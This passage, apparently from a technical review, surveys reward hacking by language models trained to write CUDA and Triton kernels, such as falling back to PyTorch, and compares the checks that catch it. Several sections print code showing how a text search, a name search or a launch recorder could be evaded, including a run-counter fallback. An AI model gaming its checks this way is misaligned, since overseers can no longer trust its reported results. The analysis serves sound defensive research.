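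The same caution applies to the statement by Woo and colleagues that reward hacking is common across kernel projects and especially prevalent in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. They cite the Kevin and AutoTriton papers for the first claim and Kevin alone for the second. Their new evidence is their own scores, and on Level 2 the verifier disqualifies DeepSeek-R1 on more tasks than it does the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

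Experience at Makora also suggests that falling back isn't limited to small models. Makora started from GPT-5 and still saw answers that simply called the baseline. At first, though, GPT-5's own kernels failed so often that an undetected fallback would have earned more reward.

### Abandoning the kernel while debugging

Models also avoid difficult kernels outside training. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 213 broken CUDA programs, some from KernelBench tasks and others from attempts at demanding kernels such as FlashAttention. Each model received the faulty code, the error log and the commands for testing a repair, and had five attempts.

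The models often passed by replacing the optimised kernel with a simpler and slower one, which the study calls "repair by degeneration". To detect this, Li and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it was correct and reached a minimum speedup. They set the minimum at 0.7x by default and varied it between 0 and 1.5x. Changing such settings could move a model's score by up to 40 percentage points.

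A repair can fail a speed requirement without being degenerate. One that runs at 0.9x fails a 1.0x requirement even if it preserves every optimisation in the original. A 1.5x requirement tests whether the model can produce a fast kernel, which is more than debugging normally involves. The 40 points are therefore not an estimate of how often models abandoned the original design.

The behaviour resembles a fallback because the model gets the right output by avoiding the part of the task that is hard for it. The models hadn't been trained on rewards from this benchmark, so a reward formula like Kevin's can't be the only cause. Their general training may have taught them to prioritise passing tests, or they may have tended towards code they could get to work.

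However, a degenerate repair is still a custom CUDA program and runs slowly, while a fallback uses PyTorch's fast kernels. A minimum speedup of 0.7x rejects many degenerate repairs but would accept a copy of a PyTorch reference at 1.0x. The two would also affect training differently. Under Kevin's formula, a fallback earns 1.3 and a simple kernel at 0.2x earns only 0.5, even though the simple kernel would be progress for a model that can barely write CUDA.

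Stricter tests suggest that strong models could still gain from returning the reference. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, describes the results of KernelBench-Verified, which tested seven models on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The benchmark compares their kernels with a PyTorch baseline that uses TF32, a faster number format with lower precision, and tests them on four hidden input distributions. The best model's mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. At 0.88x, its kernels were slower on average than the code they were meant to replace, so a reward for speed with no guard against copying would again favour returning the reference. These figures measure speed, not how often models fell back to the reference. The models had five independent attempts and no feedback, and might have done better if they could revise their code.

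### Listed first and observed first

A paper may list a hack first because it was the most frequent, the most damaging or the easiest to explain, so the order may not show which hack was found first. The current version of CUDA-L1 starts with side streams, but the team had already reported hacks that used smaller dimensions and cached results.

Hacks may not have been discovered in the order they appeared, because some are easier to notice. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that an NVIDIA H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices in a 16-bit format, so a shorter measured time proves that something is wrong. A fallback with a 1.0x speedup breaks no physical limit and looks like an unremarkable kernel, so it could go unnoticed for longer.

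General-purpose models already use PyTorch for much of a Level 2 task before any kernel training, which is the best evidence that the fallback comes first. The prompt allowed those models to use PyTorch, so doing so became a hack only when a project required custom code. No comparable measurement exists for Kevin's plain copies of the PyTorch reference.

The reports suggest that whether the fallback comes first depends on how good the model is when reinforcement learning begins. A model that usually fails gains the most reward by falling back to PyTorch, but once most of its kernels work, it gains more by faking speed. The table is consistent with this, but the projects also differ in their rules, their baselines and what their developers looked for.

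| Project | Base model | Speed baseline | Was PyTorch forbidden? | First hacks reported | Evidence about when they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in early runs, later QwQ-32B | PyTorch eager | Yes, apart from bookkeeping, in the prompt published later | Copying the reference is listed first | Early in the project, at an unknown training step |
| AutoTriton | Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning | None, because speed earned no reward | No, but the answer had to contain Triton code | A Triton kernel that the answer never calls | Valid Level 2 answers became rarer between the base model and the trained one |
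| TritonRL | Qwen3-8B | PyTorch reference | Yes, for the core computation | Leaving the computation to PyTorch | Present in general-purpose models before kernel training |
| Makora | GPT-5 | TorchInductor | A custom kernel had to do meaningful work | Six kinds of fallback, including a plain call to the baseline | During training, order unknown |
| CUDA-L1 | DeepSeek-V3 | PyTorch reference | No | Side streams are listed first in the current version | Smaller dimensions and caching observed in initial training, side streams reported later |

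## Checks that catch the fallback, and what each misses

A harness that compares only outputs and running times accepts a fallback every time. Some projects therefore also check the answer's code, most simply by searching it for forbidden words. The strongest checks monitor the program as it runs, for example by recording what executes on the GPU.

### Forbidden words

Baronio and colleagues search each answer before compiling it, and give it a reward of 0 if it contains any of the following text.

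| Text in the answer | Pattern it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional` | Copying the reference |
| `try` or `except` | Wrapping a broken kernel |
| `pass` | Inheriting from the reference |

These rules catch the examples the team published. The copy contains `torch.nn.ReLU()`, the empty subclass contains `pass`, and the wrapped kernel breaks two rules because its `except` branch also calls `torch.nn.ReLU()`. No rule covers an `if` statement that always selects PyTorch, so the text search catches one only if the PyTorch branch uses a forbidden name.

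The team later added a stricter rule because stronger models were writing kernels for simple operators and leaving convolutions in PyTorch. An answer that uses any "PyTorch functional operators" now scores 0.

The first rule must be incomplete as printed. Kevin's showcase answer, the 3D convolution, begins with `class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module)`, stores its weights in `torch.nn.Parameter` and fills them using `torch.nn.init`. A literal search for `torch.nn` would score this answer 0, yet the team reports speedups of up to 1.93x for it. The sample kernel in Kevin's prompt would also fail, because it imports `torch.nn` to define a class.

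The actual rule probably has the same exceptions as the prompt, which permits `torch.nn` for parameters, containers and initialization. These exceptions are fairly safe, because a parameter only stores numbers and a container such as `nn.Sequential` computes nothing without layers in it.

### Ways around a text search

PyTorch has several names for the same operation, so a model can avoid a forbidden name without writing a kernel:

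```python
torch.nn.ReLU()(x)     # contains torch.nn
torch.relu(x)          # the same operation
x.relu()               # the same operation again
```

The stricter rule may cover the second line, depending on which functions the team counted as functional operators. The third line is harder to catch with a list of function names, and matrix multiplication can be written without a function name, as `x @ w`.

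A model could also get around the rule within the CUDA source, a text string that contains C++ as well as GPU code, because the C++ part can call PyTorch. The sample kernel in Kevin's prompt does so legitimately when it allocates its output with `torch::zeros_like(a)`. A model could write `torch::relu(a)` in the same place. The answer would compile like a genuine extension and contain no Python call to ReLU, but PyTorch would still compute the output.

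The other two rules are also easy to avoid. A subclass needs something in its body, but a line of documentation will do instead of `pass`:

```python
class ModelNew(Model):
    """Optimised ReLU."""
```

Python also has a way to ignore errors without the words `try` and `except`:

```python
with contextlib.suppress(Exception):
    return op.relu(x)          # custom kernel
return torch.relu(x)           # runs if the kernel raised an error
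```

Baronio and colleagues don't report any of these evasions. `torch.relu(x)` seems the most likely to appear during training, because it's ordinary PyTorch that a model could write without trying to avoid the rule. The `suppress` version is much rarer in public code, so a model would be less likely to write it by chance.

### Honest code that a text search rejects

A text search can also reject genuine kernels. The reference for Kevin's convolution task includes the comment "Forward pass of the model." A plain search for `pass` would match any answer that keeps this comment, or one with a CUDA comment describing a two-pass reduction. A search that matches parts of words would find `try` in `entry` and `geometry`. The team doesn't say whether its search ignores comments or matches whole words only.

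Under Kevin's formula, a correct kernel with a 2x speedup earns 2.3, but a false alarm over one stray word reduces this to 0, the same as for code that doesn't compile. A model can easily learn to leave out a comment, though, so these false alarms should become rarer as training continues.

The cost is harder to avoid when the forbidden code is useful, as with a spare PyTorch branch for unusual shapes.

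Parsing the code would remove the accidental matches. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which a `pass` statement and the word "pass" in a comment are different things. Tehrani and colleagues at Makora use such trees to strip comments and documentation from answers, so that their system can recognise a kernel it has evaluated before and reuse the result.

Some projects require certain text instead of forbidding it. AutoTriton checked that an answer contained Triton code, but an answer could pass by defining a kernel it never called. When Liu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model on KernelBench Level 1, about 10% of its answers still contained hacks.

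### Following names from the entry class

Makora's first check looks for a connection between the kernel and the class that the harness runs. Consider a genuine answer:

```python
@triton.jit
def relu_kernel(...):
    ...

def fast_relu(x):
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    relu_kernel[grid](x, out, ...)
    return out

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return fast_relu(x)
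```

The check, called static reachability analysis, works without running the code:

1. It parses the file and lists the custom kernels. Here that is `relu_kernel`, which it recognises by the `@triton.jit` line. In a CUDA answer, it lists the functions registered through `load_inline`.
2. It starts at the entry class, `ModelNew`, and collects every name used there, including `fast_relu`.
3. If a name belongs to a function or class defined at the top level of the file, it collects the names inside that definition too. In `fast_relu` it finds `relu_kernel`.
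4. It repeats this until no new names turn up. If the collection contains at least one custom kernel, the answer passes. Otherwise the reward is 0.

One check looks for a chain of names leading from `ModelNew` to a custom kernel. A plain copy of the reference fails because the file has no custom kernel. A copy with a Forgotten Kernel, which is defined but never called, fails because no chain leads to the kernel. Unlike a ban on `torch.nn`, the check doesn't depend on which name the model used for PyTorch's ReLU.

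It is less clear whether the analysis catches the subclass. In Kevin's pattern, two classes have the same name, and Python uses only the second. If the analysis also uses only the second, it finds no kernel and rejects the answer, but if it reads both, it finds the kernel in the discarded class and accepts the answer. Tehrani and colleagues don't specify how their tool treats duplicate names.

If `forward` contains a Ghost Optimization, a condition always selects PyTorch and the call to `fast_relu(x)` never runs. The search still finds `fast_relu`, then `relu_kernel`, and the answer passes. It would also pass if `fast_relu(x)` were inside a `try` block and failed every time. The chain of names shows only that the program mentions the kernel, so Tehrani and colleagues overstate the analysis when they write that it ensures that the answer contains a kernel "actually launched during evaluation".

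Even a more careful search of the source code can't always show whether the fallback will run, because that may depend on whether the CUDA source compiles or on the shape of the input. In general, no program can determine for every other program whether a given line will run. It's much easier to run the code on the test inputs and see whether it uses the fallback.

The analysis can also reject valid code. As described, it follows names only into functions and classes. If an answer stores its kernels in a table at the top of the file, such as `KERNELS = {"relu": relu_kernel}`, and `forward` picks one from the table, the search never reaches `relu_kernel`. The answer then gets 0 even though its kernel runs normally.

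### A language model as judge

The name search should catch two of the six hacks that Makora observed: the plain call to the baseline and the Forgotten Kernel. The other four would pass because they mention a custom kernel somewhere on the path from the entry class. Makora therefore has GPT-5 read the code of every answer that passes the search, as a second check.

The judge's prompt lists the known types of hack and includes an `unknown_category` label for anything suspicious that doesn't fit the list. The label matters during reinforcement learning because training may lead the model to a variation that no fixed rule covers.

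A language model can recognise hacks that depend on what the kernel does. In the Identity Kernel hack, the name search finds a reachable kernel, but a reader can tell that the kernel only copies output PyTorch has already computed.

The try/except pattern is much harder to judge from the text. Two answers may contain the same kernel and the same PyTorch fallback, except that one has a type error in its CUDA source and therefore runs PyTorch instead of the kernel. To tell them apart, the judge would have to notice the error by reading. It could instead reject every answer with a PyTorch fallback, but then it would also reject working kernels whose fallback never runs. Makora's list has no separate category for try/except, so it isn't clear how Makora treats these answers.

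Running the name search first saves money because plain copies never reach the judge. A project on Kevin's scale could still need several hundred judge calls before each round of updates, which would be expensive.

Tehrani and colleagues give no detection rates for either check. The closest measurement is the low error rate of TritonRL's similar verifier on single-operation tasks. Another risk is that Makora's judge and the model in training may both miss the same kind of pointless kernel, because the model in training also started from GPT-5.

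### Recording which kernels run

Liu and colleagues consider language-model judges imprecise and check the execution instead. Their training environment, KernelGYM, modifies Triton's kernel launcher to record each kernel the answer executes. An answer that executes no Triton kernel counts as incorrect, so under their reward formula a copy of the reference receives 0 instead of 2.

The launch record shows whether the custom kernel ran, which a name search can't. No launch of the custom kernel appears if an `if` statement always selects PyTorch, a `try` block fails because the kernel doesn't compile, or `ModelNew` inherits everything from the reference. A genuine solution with a spare PyTorch branch passes because its custom kernel runs on the test inputs.

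KernelGYM measures each answer's running time with the PyTorch module flag `self.training` on and again with it off. Some layers use this flag to behave differently during training. It is on by default, and programs normally turn it off when they use a finished network. KernelGYM tests both settings because Liu and colleagues found a model whose code skipped the real computation when the flag was on, which made the code look faster.

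One rule rejects a candidate that "executes no Triton kernel in either mode". A single launch in one mode may therefore be enough to pass. If so, a candidate could run its kernel in one mode and PyTorch in the other, although comparing the two running times might reveal this.

A similar problem arises if the harness records launches in one run and measures speed in another. An answer could count its own calls:

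```python
    def forward(self, x):
        self.calls += 1
        if self.calls == 1:
            return fast_relu(x)        # recorded run
        return torch.relu(x)           # timed runs
```

Recording every run, including the timed ones, would reveal a fallback triggered by a run counter, but recording takes time and could distort the measurement. A harness could instead repeat the check at random moments. We know of no published model that has written such a counter, but the `self.training` hack worked on the same principle.

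### Training with and without the launch check

Liu and colleagues also measured how the launch check affects training. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate kernel-writing sessions by GPT-5. They then ran reinforcement learning with and without the check, keeping the other settings the same. For each task, the model made 16 attempts of up to three turns.

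To compare the resulting models, they generated eight answers per task on KernelBench's Level 2 and counted those that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. They applied the launch check to both models' answers, so a fallback counted as a failure even for the model trained without the check.

With the check, the share of successful answers rose steadily, but without it the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. A run that kept the check but replaced the team's own method for calculating advantages with GRPO improved for longer, levelling off after roughly 200 steps.

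This is better evidence than the Kevin team's account, because only one setting changed. The Kevin team thinks that dividing by the standard deviation helps fallbacks take over. The formula that Liu and colleagues use compares each answer with the average of the others, without that division. So if fallbacks caused the stall, they can do so without it.

The check doesn't ensure the kernels are useful. Even with the check, the share of answers at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 100 steps, while the share that only matched PyTorch kept rising. The model had learned to write a small kernel and leave most of the computation to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and don't count it as hacking.

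In a larger run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of hacked answers on Level 2 fell from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to around 3%. Many answers were therefore failing the check at the start, before any kernel had earned a reward. On Level 1, the trained model's rate was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton.

But the same kind of check produced these percentages and shaped the training. We can conclude from them that the model stopped submitting answers it had learned would fail, but they don't include hacks that the check can't detect.

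### A kernel that runs but does little

The launch check accepts any answer that runs a custom kernel, regardless of what the kernel contributes. It would therefore accept the three Makora decoys that run one: the Identity Kernel, the No-op Kernel and the Unused Output.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the custom kernel only adds up channels, and PyTorch does everything else. The kernel accounts for 0.014% of GPU time. (The ratio printed next to this figure implies 0.14%, which is still tiny.) The answer passes because the kernel did run.

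Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's Level 2 answers passed the launch check, were correct, and ran at least as fast as PyTorch. TritonRL's verifier, which requires Triton to do all the core computation, accepted a correct AutoTriton answer on only 1% of Level 2 tasks, even with ten attempts at each. The evaluations differ in other ways, but most of the answers that passed the launch check probably left the main operation to PyTorch.

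A launch record shows more reliably than a language-model judge whether a kernel ran, but a judge can also consider whether the kernel mattered, so the criticism of judges is only partly justified. A project could use both, or check which PyTorch operators ran alongside the custom kernel.

### Forbidding PyTorch's operators at run time

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the last approach in *MusaCoder*. They work at Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, and train models to write kernels in CUDA and in MUSA, the company's equivalent for its own chips. Their harness, MooreEval, analyses the source code and lists the PyTorch operators called inside `ModelNew.forward()` using a profiler, which records the operations a program performs.

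The profiler avoids the problem of multiple names because it records operations under their names in ATen, the library of basic operators beneath PyTorch's Python interface. Whether an answer uses `torch.nn.ReLU()`, `torch.relu(x)` or `x.relu()`, the record contains `aten::relu`. A call to `torch::relu(x)` from the C++ part of a CUDA extension should show up the same way.

Cheng and colleagues allow answers to call only 42 PyTorch operators, which mostly create tensors, change their shape, copy them or convert their number format. Matrix multiplications, convolutions and sums aren't on the list, so an answer that calls any of them fails, even if its output is correct and it also runs a custom kernel.

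Profiling catches all four main patterns when PyTorch does the computation, including a failed `try` block and a branch that always selects PyTorch. It also catches the Identity Kernel, whose final Triton copy looks like a genuine launch, because the profiler has already recorded PyTorch's GRU.

MooreEval's operator check also rejects partly custom answers, including good ones. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the model's Triton kernels account for 86.15% of the GPU time and only a convolution remains in PyTorch. That answer passes KernelGYM's launch check but would fail MooreEval's. Liu and colleagues defend leaving the convolution in PyTorch because NVIDIA's library for it is so highly tuned that their small models struggled to match it. Cheng and colleagues want kernels that don't depend on such libraries, so for them the rejection is correct.

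The list as printed can also reject a genuine kernel over a harmless memory allocation. It permits `aten::zeros` and `aten::empty_like` but not `aten::zeros_like`, which Kevin's sample kernel uses to allocate its output. A model could easily switch to `empty_like`, especially since MooreEval's feedback names the forbidden operator and includes a reminder to write its own kernel.

### Gaps in the operator ban

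An operator ban doesn't itself require a custom kernel to run. On a badly designed task whose output is always 1, an answer could return a tensor of ones using only permitted operators. A model could also avoid writing the kernel by calling NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library directly from its C++ code, without going through PyTorch's ATen library. A rule against library calls in the source code could prevent this.

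`torch.compile` could undermine both runtime checks, because TorchInductor generates Triton kernels. A launch recorder that doesn't distinguish these kernels from ones the model wrote might accept a compiled copy of the reference. The ATen record might also miss simple operations that the compiler has fused into a generated kernel. A text rule that searches for `torch.compile` would help, because it is easy to run and produces few false positives.

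MooreEval looks for forbidden operators only after an answer has passed every correctness test. Unless the static analysis catches it earlier, a PyTorch fallback that passes only some of the tests therefore escapes the ban and still earns partial credit. Its reward is −0.5 + 0.5q, where q is the share of tests it passes. A fallback that was correct on four of five inputs would earn −0.1, while code that didn't compile would earn −1.

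### What a failed check should cost

MusaCoder's paper is inconsistent about the reward for a detected fallback, which is 0 in the description of the harness but −1 in the reward formula. Failed compilations earn −1, so a detected fallback scores higher than a failed compilation only if its reward is 0.

Suppose that 15 of a model's 16 answers to a task fail to compile and the other is a detected fallback. If the fallback earns 0, it gets the largest possible advantage, the same as if it had gone undetected. If it earns −1, its advantage is zero. The formula is therefore the safer version, and the paper's appendix also describes a negative penalty.

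A check protects training only if a detected fallback earns no more reward than a genuine attempt that fails. Kevin's harness meets this condition because it gives both a reward of 0.

### The checks compared

The table shows how each check handles the four main patterns and three cases where the answer also contains a custom kernel. "Observed" marks a result from real model answers, "stated" marks a pattern that the developers say their check covers, and "inferred" marks a result that follows from how the check works. The entries for the operator ban are for answers that pass every correctness test.

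| Pattern | Kevin's text rules | Makora's name search | Makora's judge | KernelGYM's launch check | MooreEval's operator ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy of the reference | Catches it if it uses a forbidden name (stated) | Catches it (stated) | Not needed | Catches it (inferred) | Catches it (stated) |
| Subclass of the reference | Catches it if the body is `pass` (stated) | Depends on how it treats duplicate classes (inferred) | Probably catches it (inferred) | Catches it (inferred) | Catches it (inferred) |
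| `try` block whose kernel fails to compile | Catches it (stated) | Misses it (inferred) | Uncertain (inferred) | Catches it (inferred) | Catches it (inferred) |
| Branch that always selects PyTorch | Catches it only if it uses a forbidden name (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Catches it (stated) | Catches it (inferred) | Catches it (inferred) |
| Kernel defined but never called | Catches it only if it uses a forbidden name (inferred) | Catches it (stated) | Not needed | Catches it (observed) | Catches it if PyTorch computes the output (inferred) |
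| Kernel that copies PyTorch's finished output | Catches it only if it uses a forbidden name (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Catches it (stated) | Misses it (inferred) | Catches it (inferred) |
| Custom kernel for a minor step, PyTorch for the rest | Catches it under the stricter rule (stated) | Misses it (inferred) | Depends on whether the kernel does meaningful work (inferred) | Accepts it (observed) | Catches it (stated) |

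## Removing the incentive, and what models did next

Giving every fallback a reward of 0 doesn't teach a model to write kernels. If a weak model's genuine attempts all fail, they also get 0, and the model has nothing to learn from. Some genuine kernels have to score higher than a fallback, so researchers have also changed the starting model, the tasks and the reward formula.

### A stronger starting model

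Baronio and colleagues responded to the early hacks by replacing their 7B model with QwQ-32B. They reasoned that the base model must write some working kernels at the start, or the reward is too sparse to learn from. QwQ-32B met this condition, solving 56% of the test tasks when given 128 tries at each.

Besides switching to QwQ-32B, the team tightened its format checks and began training on a mix of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks, and no experiment separates the effects of these three changes. The stricter checks are probably the main reason plain copies ended, because they gave a copy a score of 0 whichever model wrote it. But they can't explain why QwQ-32B learned to write CUDA, since a check adds no working kernels to a group. The most likely reason is that QwQ-32B was a stronger base model.

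At Makora, Tehrani and colleagues trained Qwen models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the reward soon stopped rising. They concluded that these models could write kernels for only a limited number of problems, and chose GPT-5 instead. They don't link the plateau to fallbacks, and model size may not fully explain it. In the Kevin project, QwQ-32B's reward also levelled off after about 50 steps of single-turn training, but rose steadily with multi-turn training.

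A strong base model doesn't remove the incentive either. GPT-5 produced all six hacks that Makora reported, and the Kevin team saw its stronger models take a new shortcut.

### Supervised training on kernels

A project that can't start from GPT-5 can first train a smaller model to imitate working kernels. This should make genuine successes more common in each group and copies rarer, so a copy is less often the only rewarded answer. It works only if the examples are genuine, since KernelLLM learned from its training examples to rely on library routines.

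*DRTriton* (2026) trains its model on 2,026 pairs of PyTorch and Triton programs before reinforcement learning. Each pair covers a single operation, and DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2 wrote the Triton version, which had to pass verification. The stated reason is that without this step, most of the model's programs would fail to compile and reinforcement learning would have almost no reward to learn from.

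Cheng and colleagues had this problem with convolutions, where their model's accuracy was close to zero at first. They added many convolution variants to the supervised data, with worked reasoning that lists forbidden PyTorch fallbacks among the mistakes to avoid. They then trained the model on its own verified answers, keeping a varied set instead of only the fastest so that the model would still explore during reinforcement learning. If every answer to a task still fails, their system turns the task into a repair exercise by showing the model the failed code and the error.

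Tehrani and colleagues object that extensive supervised training brings back the need for data that reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid.

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of such a stage. It describes training ByteDance's Seed1.6, a 230-billion-parameter model. The first attempt at reinforcement learning collapsed after 17 steps. In the final recipe, the model trains on single-turn tasks, then imitates its own successful multi-turn sessions, and only then starts multi-turn reinforcement learning.

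When the researchers left out the imitation stage, the reward collapsed again. The last version before the collapse beat `torch.compile` on 49.8% of KernelBench tasks, compared with 96.8% for the full recipe. The model's output had become increasingly random and incoherent, a different failure from copying the reference. The experiment shows that imitation can stabilise training, but it doesn't show that imitation reduces fallbacks.

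There is less evidence about hacking itself. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), which doesn't concern kernels, reports reward hacking when reinforcement learning began from scratch or from an early supervised checkpoint. The reward rose while the success rate stayed low. This fits the argument, but the paper gives it as an example and doesn't measure how often it happens.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues first trained their models to imitate GPT-5 on 8,000 five-turn sessions, but about 20% of the 14B model's Level 2 answers still failed the hacking check when reinforcement learning began.

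### Easy and hard tasks

Baronio and colleagues found it critical that an average batch contain both easier and harder tasks. Their evidence is that the 14B model's reward soon levelled off when it trained only on easy tasks. They didn't test whether the mix affects hacking, which would require counting fallbacks under different mixes.

Adding easy tasks to the batch would affect copying on hard tasks only indirectly, if at all. GRPO compares answers to the same task, so an easy task doesn't change the advantage of an answer that copies the PyTorch reference on a hard one. Easy tasks do add groups in which genuine kernels work, and that practice may carry over to harder tasks.

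"Easy" can also mean either that a kernel is easy to write or that PyTorch's version is easy to beat. A ReLU kernel is easy to write, but PyTorch's version is hard to beat, so copying it remains attractive. Liu and colleagues point out that Level 2 isn't necessarily harder than Level 1 for current models, because Level 1 often requires beating a highly tuned single operation. Copying should be least attractive on tasks where a simple kernel already beats PyTorch, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

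Other projects choose their tasks differently. *DICE* (2026), which trains diffusion language models to write CUDA, starts with single operations and moves on to whole networks, because hard problems early in training produce few rewards. Makora had a language model rate each task from 0 to 5 and kept only those rated above 2, because it expected easy tasks to teach GPT-5 little. The right difficulty seems to depend on the model. Neither project measured how its choice of tasks affected fallbacks.

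### A reward of zero at the reference's speed

Changing the reward formula is a more direct remedy. Suppose that a correct answer earns

reward = max(0, speedup − 1)

and an incorrect one earns 0. A copy of the reference at exactly 1.0x now earns 0, the same as a failure, while a genuine kernel at 1.5x earns 0.5. Training therefore no longer reinforces a lone copy among failures.

In practice, measured times vary, so a lone copy that happens to run at 1.01x would again get the largest possible advantage. The threshold needs a margin wider than the timing noise. For example, subtracting 1.05 instead of 1 would give no reward to any answer up to 1.05x. The choice of baseline also matters, because a copy passed through `torch.compile` may beat PyTorch eager by more than any such margin.

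The formula also gives no reward to a correct kernel that runs at 0.6x the speed of PyTorch, so a model gets no credit for learning to write working CUDA until its code is faster. In Kevin's evaluation, QwQ-32B solved 56% of the tasks but matched PyTorch's speed on only 23%, so every kernel it wrote for the other 77% would have earned 0.

Training over several turns would reduce this problem by giving slow kernels credit for faster ones that follow. In Kevin's layer normalisation example, the first kernel ran at 0.6x the reference's speed and the second at 4.27x. Under the threshold formula, the second would get a reward of 3.27, and the first would get 1.31 for leading to it, using Kevin's discount factor of 0.4. A slow kernel would still get no reward if no later kernel beat the reference.

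### Why Kevin's run without a bonus doesn't test this

When Baronio and colleagues removed the correctness bonus, the reward was just the speedup, so an undetected copy of the PyTorch reference still earned 1.0. This was 0.4 more than a genuine kernel with a 0.6x speedup would earn, the same gap as with the bonus.

The team doesn't say which format checks were active. If they caught every copy, copies earned 0 with every bonus the team tried, and the experiment compared only ways to balance correctness against speed.

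The result is also hard to interpret, because the reward levelled off both without a bonus and in the team's ordinary single-turn run. It is not evidence about how a reward that starts above 1.0x would perform.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) also uses the plain speedup as its reward, so an undetected copy would earn 1.0 there as well.

### Speed thresholds in 2026 projects

*CUDA Agent* uses something close to a threshold reward. Dai and colleagues give −1 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it takes over 5% less time than PyTorch eager, and 3 if it also beats `torch.compile` by that margin. An undetected copy of the PyTorch reference therefore still gets 1, two points more than an incorrect answer.

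This is less risky with a strong model. Judging by Seed1.6's results before training, its best answers would have averaged at most about 1.2 points, slightly more than a copy of the reference would score. But a copy passed through `torch.compile` would score 2 wherever the compiler beats eager mode by more than 5%, so the team also blocks calls to `torch.nn.functional` while the answer runs.

Dai and colleagues compared these steps with a reward equal to the speedup over `torch.compile`. Both versions solved nearly all tasks, but the stepped reward produced much faster kernels:

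| Reward | Tasks solved | Faster than `torch.compile` | Mean speedup over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25x |
| Steps with 5% margins | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11x |

The researchers' explanation is that a few very large speedups on easy tasks distort a plain speedup reward, while a stepped reward gives credit for reaching a clear target. The comparison measures only speed, so it supports using thresholds to get faster kernels but doesn't show whether they reduce fallbacks.

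In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) reward correct code with the base-2 logarithm of its speedup, which is zero at 1.0x. They limit this reward to between −0.5 and 4. Code that doesn't compile gets −3, and code with wrong outputs gets −2 times the share of tests it fails.

A score of zero at 1.0x doesn't remove the incentive to copy the reference, because failed kernels score lower, so training would still reinforce a copy when the other attempts fail. The formula can also score a correct but slow kernel below an incorrect one. A correct kernel at 0.6x gets −0.5, while one that fails one test in five gets −0.4.

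The choice of baseline could further increase the reward for copying. Mahmud and colleagues measure speedup against the original sequential program and label its running time as CPU time in their formula. If the harness runs a PyTorch reference on the CPU, a copy that runs on the GPU could earn a reward of up to 4.

*AMDKernelVault* squares the logarithm of the speedup, so the speed bonus is very small near 1.0x and timing noise hardly affects it. The bonus is only 0.007 at 1.1x, compared with 0.375 at 2x. But a copy of the reference still earns the fixed credit for compiling and being correct.

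The next table compares the formulas, assuming no check catches the copy. It omits the terms that Mahmud and colleagues add for code structure and stable timings.

| Reward | Failed compilation | Copy at 1.0x | Genuine kernel at 0.6x | Genuine kernel at 2.0x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, speedup − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Plain speedup, as in Kevin's run without a bonus | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
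| *AMDKernelVault* | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.78 |
| Dai and colleagues | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Only the first formula gives a copy no more reward than a failed compilation, and none of these projects uses it. It also gives the slow genuine kernel no reward. A reliable check for copies avoids this trade-off, because it can set a copy's reward to 0 without changing the slow kernel's.

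### Fusing the cheap operations

With plain copies blocked, Kevin's stronger models still used PyTorch for the convolution in Level 2 tasks and fused only simple operations such as ReLU and max.

A model could earn more reward by keeping PyTorch's convolution than by writing its own. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds, 9 for the convolution and 1 for everything else. If the model keeps the convolution and writes a fused kernel that halves the time for the other operations, the total is 9.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.05x, and the reward under Kevin's formula is 1.35. If the model also writes its own convolution, and that kernel runs at 0.6x PyTorch's speed, the total is 15.5 milliseconds and the reward is 0.95.

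A speedup threshold of 1.2x would exclude every partly custom answer of this kind. Even if the small operations took no time, the convolution would still take 9 milliseconds, so the speedup couldn't exceed 1.11x. A threshold of 1.0x wouldn't be enough, because the partly custom answer is faster than the reference.

The Kevin team's stricter ban on PyTorch operators forced the model to write the convolution itself. In one example the team selected, Kevin fixed the convolution's filter size at compile time on the seventh turn, which let the compiler unroll three nested loops, and the speedup reached 1.93x. The team doesn't report how common partial fusion was before or after the stricter rule.

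### Rewarding the share of GPU time

Liu and colleagues still allowed PyTorch operators and looked for another remedy for lazy optimisation. The share of answers that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch had stalled early in training, and they wanted to raise it.

They first suspected unstable training. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so they discarded answers on which the two disagreed too much. Training became steadier, but the 1.2x share peaked no higher than before, so they concluded that the reward was at fault.

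Their profiling-based reward adds a term for how much of the work the custom kernels do:

profiling ratio = GPU time in the model's own kernels ÷ total GPU time

reward = 1 + speedup + profiling ratio

This applies only to correct answers, and the speedup term is still capped at 3. The table applies the formula to the 10-millisecond task, assuming that all of the running time is GPU time.

| Answer | Speedup | Profiling ratio | Reward without the ratio | Reward with it |
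|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small operations fused, convolution in PyTorch | 1.05x | 0.05 | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| Everything custom, with a slow convolution | 0.65x | 1.00 | 1.65 | 2.65 |

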